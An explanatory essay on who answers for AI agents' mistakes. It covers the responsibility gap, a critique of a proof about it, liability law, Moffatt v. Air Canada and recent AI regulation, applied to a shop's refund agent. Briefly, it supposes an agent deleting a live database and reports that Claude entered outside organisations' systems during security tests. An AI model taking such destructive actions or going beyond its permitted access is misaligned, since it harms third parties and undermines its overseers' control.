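A complete record can show that the refund agent turned down a valid request, and why, but not who has to answer for the mistake. Some philosophers have argued that nobody can answer for the mistakes of certain machines, and in 2026 two researchers offered a mathematical proof. Courts and legislators have mostly looked for a company to hold responsible instead.

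### The responsibility gap

The argument goes back to Andreas Matthias, who holds in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do in normal use. The same principle applies to a candle, even though it needs no written manual. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down the house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could expect that.

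Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that learn while they work. He imagines a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

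Unlike the lift, the refund agent uses a model that normally stays fixed between releases. Its behaviour varies for other reasons, such as sampling and changes in the data it reads. But the difficulty is similar, because nobody at the shop can predict which customer's delivery date the agent will misread.

In a footnote, Matthias considers whether statistics could close the responsibility gap. He rejects the idea because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. But responsibility does not usually require a guarantee. Suppose the shop's tests show that the agent wrongly refuses 1 request in 100, and the shop handles 1,000 requests a month. The shop cannot predict which requests will be wrongly refused, but it can expect about ten a month. It chose to run the agent knowing this, and it can set aside money and staff to correct the errors.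 Matthias comes close to this view in another footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

### Can existing institutions absorb the gap?

Several philosophers deny that the gap is a serious problem. The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be harmful. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) summarise other replies in *The Accountability Horizon*. Königs questions whether such gaps are a problem, and Tibebu and Shemtaga count him among those who think existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. Tigard proposes a forward-looking responsibility to correct what went wrong. Goetze argues that people can bear vicarious responsibility for systems with which they are "morally entangled".

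Matthias describes how society can spread such losses through taxes and insurance. If a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. This works when the loss falls on the public body that chose to take the risk, but it is less fair to a customer who had no say in the shop's decision to use an agent.

Another reply is that the word "autonomous" makes the gap look larger than it is. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers use the word for a system that runs without step-by-step direction, while philosophers since Kant have used it for a being that can give itself moral law. No current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense. They argue that when an agent deletes a live database, people have defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment.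 A company that attributes the deletion to the agent's "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from those decisions.

These replies do not close every kind of gap. The literature that Tibebu and Shemtaga review distinguishes blame for a harm from the duties to explain it, to answer for it publicly and to prevent it. The shop can explain the refusal, pay the customer and improve its tests even if no individual deserves blame. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling the power of companies such as Google and Apple, and of rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

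### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove that some gaps cannot be closed. They model a group of people and AI agents who jointly produce outcomes, and they treat responsibility for each type of outcome as a quantity to divide among the members. A legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** a member bears responsibility only if their action affected the outcome.
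- **Foreseeability Bound:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

They measure an agent's autonomy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of the agent's actions that its supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. In their hospital example, a diagnostic agent scores 0.30 for executive autonomy and 0.85 for epistemic autonomy, so its overall autonomy is 0.255.

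The theorem concerns feedback loops, in which an agent's output influences a person whose response influences the agent in turn. Let $|C|$ be the number of members in the smallest loop that contains both people and AI agents, and let $a$ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga's result is that no division satisfies all four axioms when

$$a > 1 - \frac{1}{|C|}.$$

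They call the right-hand side the Accountability Horizon. The proof has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. By Attributability, everyone outside the loop has a share of zero.
2. To foresee such an outcome, a member would have to predict the autonomous agents in the loop. The proof limits how much information any member has about them and concludes that no member could give the outcome a probability above $1-a$.
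3. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can exceed $1-a$ either. Together, the shares come to at most $|C|(1-a)$.
4. Completeness requires a total of 1. If $|C|(1-a)$ is less than 1, which is the same condition as the one above, the axioms contradict each other.

Suppose a supervisor, the refund agent and a reviewing agent form a loop, and both agents have an autonomy of 0.8. That is above the threshold for three members, which is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Each member can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility, or 0.6 in total, and under the axioms nobody can bear the other 0.4. If the agents' autonomy were 0.6, the three members could together bear up to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, enough to cover all of the responsibility.

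Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight boards cannot remove the shortfall while autonomy stays the same. To remove it, a deployer would have to make the agents less autonomous, redesign the system without feedback loops, or give up one of the axioms. If this is correct, even perfect records would leave part of the responsibility unassigned in some systems.

### Problems with the proof

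Step 2 does not follow, because a limit on information is not a limit on probability. Suppose a shop pays 95% of refund requests. Someone who knows nothing else about a particular request should still put the probability of payment at 95%. With $a = 0.8$, the proof would limit that probability to at most 20%.

The paper's appendix contains the term that is missing from the main proof. For an outcome $o$, it bounds a person's probability by

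$$P(o) + \sqrt{I/2},$$

where $P(o)$ is how often the outcome occurs in general and $I$ measures what the person's knowledge adds. Autonomy can make $I$ small, but it does not make $P(o)$ small. The proof then drops $P(o)$ and treats $1-a$ as a limit on the whole probability. For the common outcome above, three uninformed members could bear up to 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 between them, so the contradiction disappears.

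A rare outcome still produces a contradiction, but autonomy does not cause it. If three human clerks together make a slip once in a hundred cases and none of them can foresee it, each can bear at most 1% of the responsibility under the Foreseeability Bound. That leaves 97% unassigned, even though no AI is involved. The companion result, that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold, fails for the same reason, since its proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1.

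Step 1 also has a problem, because people outside the loop can affect its outcomes. The appendix argues that they can't, since changing their actions doesn't change the rules by which the members respond. But it can change what the members respond to. If the head of customer service raises the refund limit from 50 to 500 dollars, the agent will pay refunds that it would otherwise have escalated. A model in which she has no causal effect excludes the most obvious person to hold responsible.

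Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that the test checks only the model's internal consistency. The simulations calculated the shortfall from the theorem's own formula, so they could not have exposed an error in its derivation.

Even if the theorem were sound, it would rarely apply to an agent behind a gate. An autonomy of 0.8 requires at least 80% of the agent's actions to fall outside what its supervisor would approve. A refund agent whose actions are mostly approved lookups and payments is far below any threshold.

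### Liability without foresight

The Foreseeability Bound is also doubtful as a principle. Under strict liability, a person must compensate a victim even if they took every reasonable precaution. Legal systems commonly apply it to defective products and unusually dangerous activities. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If a courier company's driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the company has to pay, although nobody at head office could have foreseen that accident.

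The usual justification is that the company chose the activity and profits from it. It is also better able than the victim to take precautions and buy insurance. These reasons apply whether or not the company could have predicted the particular accident.

Some legal rules also conflict with capped shares. Under joint and several liability, when several defendants cause a single indivisible harm, a court may hold each of them liable for the whole amount, and they divide it among themselves afterwards. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule in support of Completeness, but it fits poorly with their Foreseeability Bound because it can make someone pay far more than the share they could have foreseen. If compensation for a 38-dollar kettle followed the shares in the three-member example, the customer could claim at most 22.80 dollars, and two computer programs would owe 15.20 of that.

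A defender of the axiom could reply that strict liability only distributes costs, and that real responsibility means deserving blame. In that narrower sense, it is plausible that nobody should be blamed more than their foresight warrants. But then Completeness loses its appeal, because some harms are nobody's fault. Accountability can instead mean explaining one's conduct, accepting judgement and facing consequences, and this does not require having foreseen the particular act.

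Traditional vicarious liability does not fit AI agents well, because it makes one person answer for another's wrong, and software is not a person who can commit a wrong. Courts can avoid this difficulty by treating the agent's output as the deployer's own conduct, as a Canadian tribunal did in 2024.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice*, the chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduction after his trip and linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted this. Air Canada refused his application. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that he could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site.

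Air Canada also argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for it (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

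Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. The law firm Lerners lists its elements: the airline owed him a duty of care, it negligently gave him misleading information, he relied on that information, and he lost money as a result. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages.

The ruling is good evidence that blaming the chatbot is a weak defence, but it came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also rested on the airline's failure to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy. A deployer that had tested its system thoroughly could argue that its case is different, although it might still lose on other grounds, such as breach of a promise to the customer.

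### Statutes and official frameworks in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Three of its articles resemble parts of a task contract:

- Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it.
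- Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and monitor the system. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months and report serious incidents immediately.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws, such as AI used as a safety component. Most high-risk systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Agents change often, so deployers will probably dispute whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

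An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk. The National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the sensitive uses. The agent could fall under the Act's stricter duties if the shop also used it to decide which customers may buy on credit. The postponement does not affect the separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

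These duties also concern how a deployer prepares, and meeting them does not guarantee good results. A supervisor can have the required training and authority and still miss most errors, as the experiments on human reviewers showed. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than the time many customers have to sue, so a cautious deployer will keep logs longer.

Compensation falls mainly under other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if the victim cannot prove negligence. If a court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and it fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original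 manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so a customer could not use it to claim a missing refund.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. As Medsker and Virmani note, the Commission has withdrawn the proposal, so victims who bring such claims depend largely on national law.

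A California law, AB 316, addresses Matthias's argument directly. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants are not automatically liable and may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. A deployer can therefore argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem.

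Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance. Tibebu and Shemtaga summarise its four recommendations as limiting risks through design, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls and enabling end users to act responsibly. In Australia, a parliamentary committee published its final report on AI on 24 November 2026. Neely reports that its Recommendation 22 to the government would require legal frameworks to be able to hold people and companies accountable when agents carry out tasks that would otherwise be their responsibility. The recommendation has no legal force.

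In April 2026, US banking agencies issued guidance on managing the risks of models, but Hsu and colleagues note that it excludes generative and agentic AI. They see this exclusion as one reason regulators lack a common vocabulary for discussing agents with banks.

### What a declared contract changes in a dispute

The task contract is an internal document, despite its name. The agent cannot be a party to a legal agreement, and the customer has probably never seen the task contract's rules. The shop's legal obligations come from its terms of sale and the law, but the task contract can still affect a dispute, mainly as evidence.

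The declared expectation records the standard the shop set for itself, so a court can see that in version 1.0.0 the shop promised a refund to customers who asked by day 30. The court may also decide that that standard was too low. If consumer law gives buyers longer to return faulty goods, an agent that follows the 30-day rule perfectly will still break the law.

The contract also shows what the shop foresaw. Rule R05 forbids the agent to treat a failed lookup as a "yes" or a "no", so the shop can hardly argue later that it never imagined one. This evidence of foresight can hurt a deployer that wrote the rule but never enforced it, and help one that installed a gate and tested it. Neely describes a demonstration of a gate by the software company ServiceNow, in which an agent could process refunds under 25 dollars. An 18-dollar refund went through, while software outside the model stopped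 a 40-dollar request. A record of the blocked request is evidence that the limit worked.

Test results can also be used for or against the shop. A measured error rate of 1% shows that the shop tested the agent, but also that it knew some customers would be wrongly refused. Whether running the agent was reasonable then depends on the size of the harm and how quickly the shop corrects mistakes. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for kettle refunds if customers can easily appeal to a person, but it would be much harder to defend for decisions about medical treatment.

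The strength of this evidence depends on who produced it. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between claims the deployer only asserts, claims it has tested in its own environment, and claims a qualified independent assessor has tested. They also want each claim to be specific enough that evidence could disprove it. For instance, a claim that people approve an agent's actions fails if the approval logs show that they accept them reflexively. A customer's lawyer could use the same test against a shop that relies on its supervisor's approvals.

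Finally, the contract names an owner for the rules and a supervisor for difficult cases, so the shop knows who has to explain a failure. The shop can also make separate agreements with its suppliers, such as one in which the model provider guarantees that it will announce new versions. These arrangements determine which companies bear the cost, but they do not reduce what the shop owes the customer.

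### Applying the rules to a wrong refund

The customer whose kettle arrived on 20 December asked for a refund on 12 January, 23 days later. Suppose the shop's terms of sale promise a refund to customers who ask within 30 days of delivery, and the agent refused. In common-law countries, a business that breaks such a promise is usually liable even if it was not at fault. The shop owes her 38 dollars, and she does not have to show why the agent failed.

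The cause matters for what happens next inside the shop and between the shop and its suppliers:

| Cause of the refusal | Who has to explain it inside the shop | Who else might bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a correct date | The owner of the contract, who accepted the agent's tested error rate | The agent's supplier, if it guaranteed a level of accuracy |
| The courier supplied the wrong date | The manager responsible for the order database | The courier, if its agreement covers wrong data |
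| The contract said 14 days instead of 30 | The owner of the contract | Nobody |
| The supervisor told the agent to refuse | The supervisor, and the manager who set the workload | Nobody |

In the first row, Matthias would be right that nobody could foresee this particular misreading. Whether or not anyone deserves blame, the shop still owes the money, and the owner has to explain why the error rate was acceptable and why no check caught the mistake.

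An agent can also create an obligation that its contract forbids. Suppose it tells a customer on day 25 that she has until day 60 to return her kettle, and she waits until day 45. Under R02, the agent must refuse the return. But she relied on what the shop's system told her, much as Moffatt relied on the chatbot, so she has a good argument for compensation. The shop cannot rebut that argument by citing an internal rule she never saw.

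If the agent instead pays the refund to an impostor, the shop can generally reclaim the money as a payment made by mistake, provided it can find the recipient. The shop bears the loss until it recovers the money, and the real customer keeps any right to a refund. The shop could tell from the trace whether the agent skipped the identity check or the sign-in service wrongly confirmed the impostor. If the error was in the sign-in service, the shop may have a claim against the service's supplier.

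People who have no agreement with the deployer are in a weaker position. The organisations whose systems Claude entered during Anthropic's security tests had no agreement with Anthropic that protected them from those tests. They may have to prove that Anthropic failed to take reasonable care, for example by not checking that the test machines were offline, and Anthropic holds most of the evidence.
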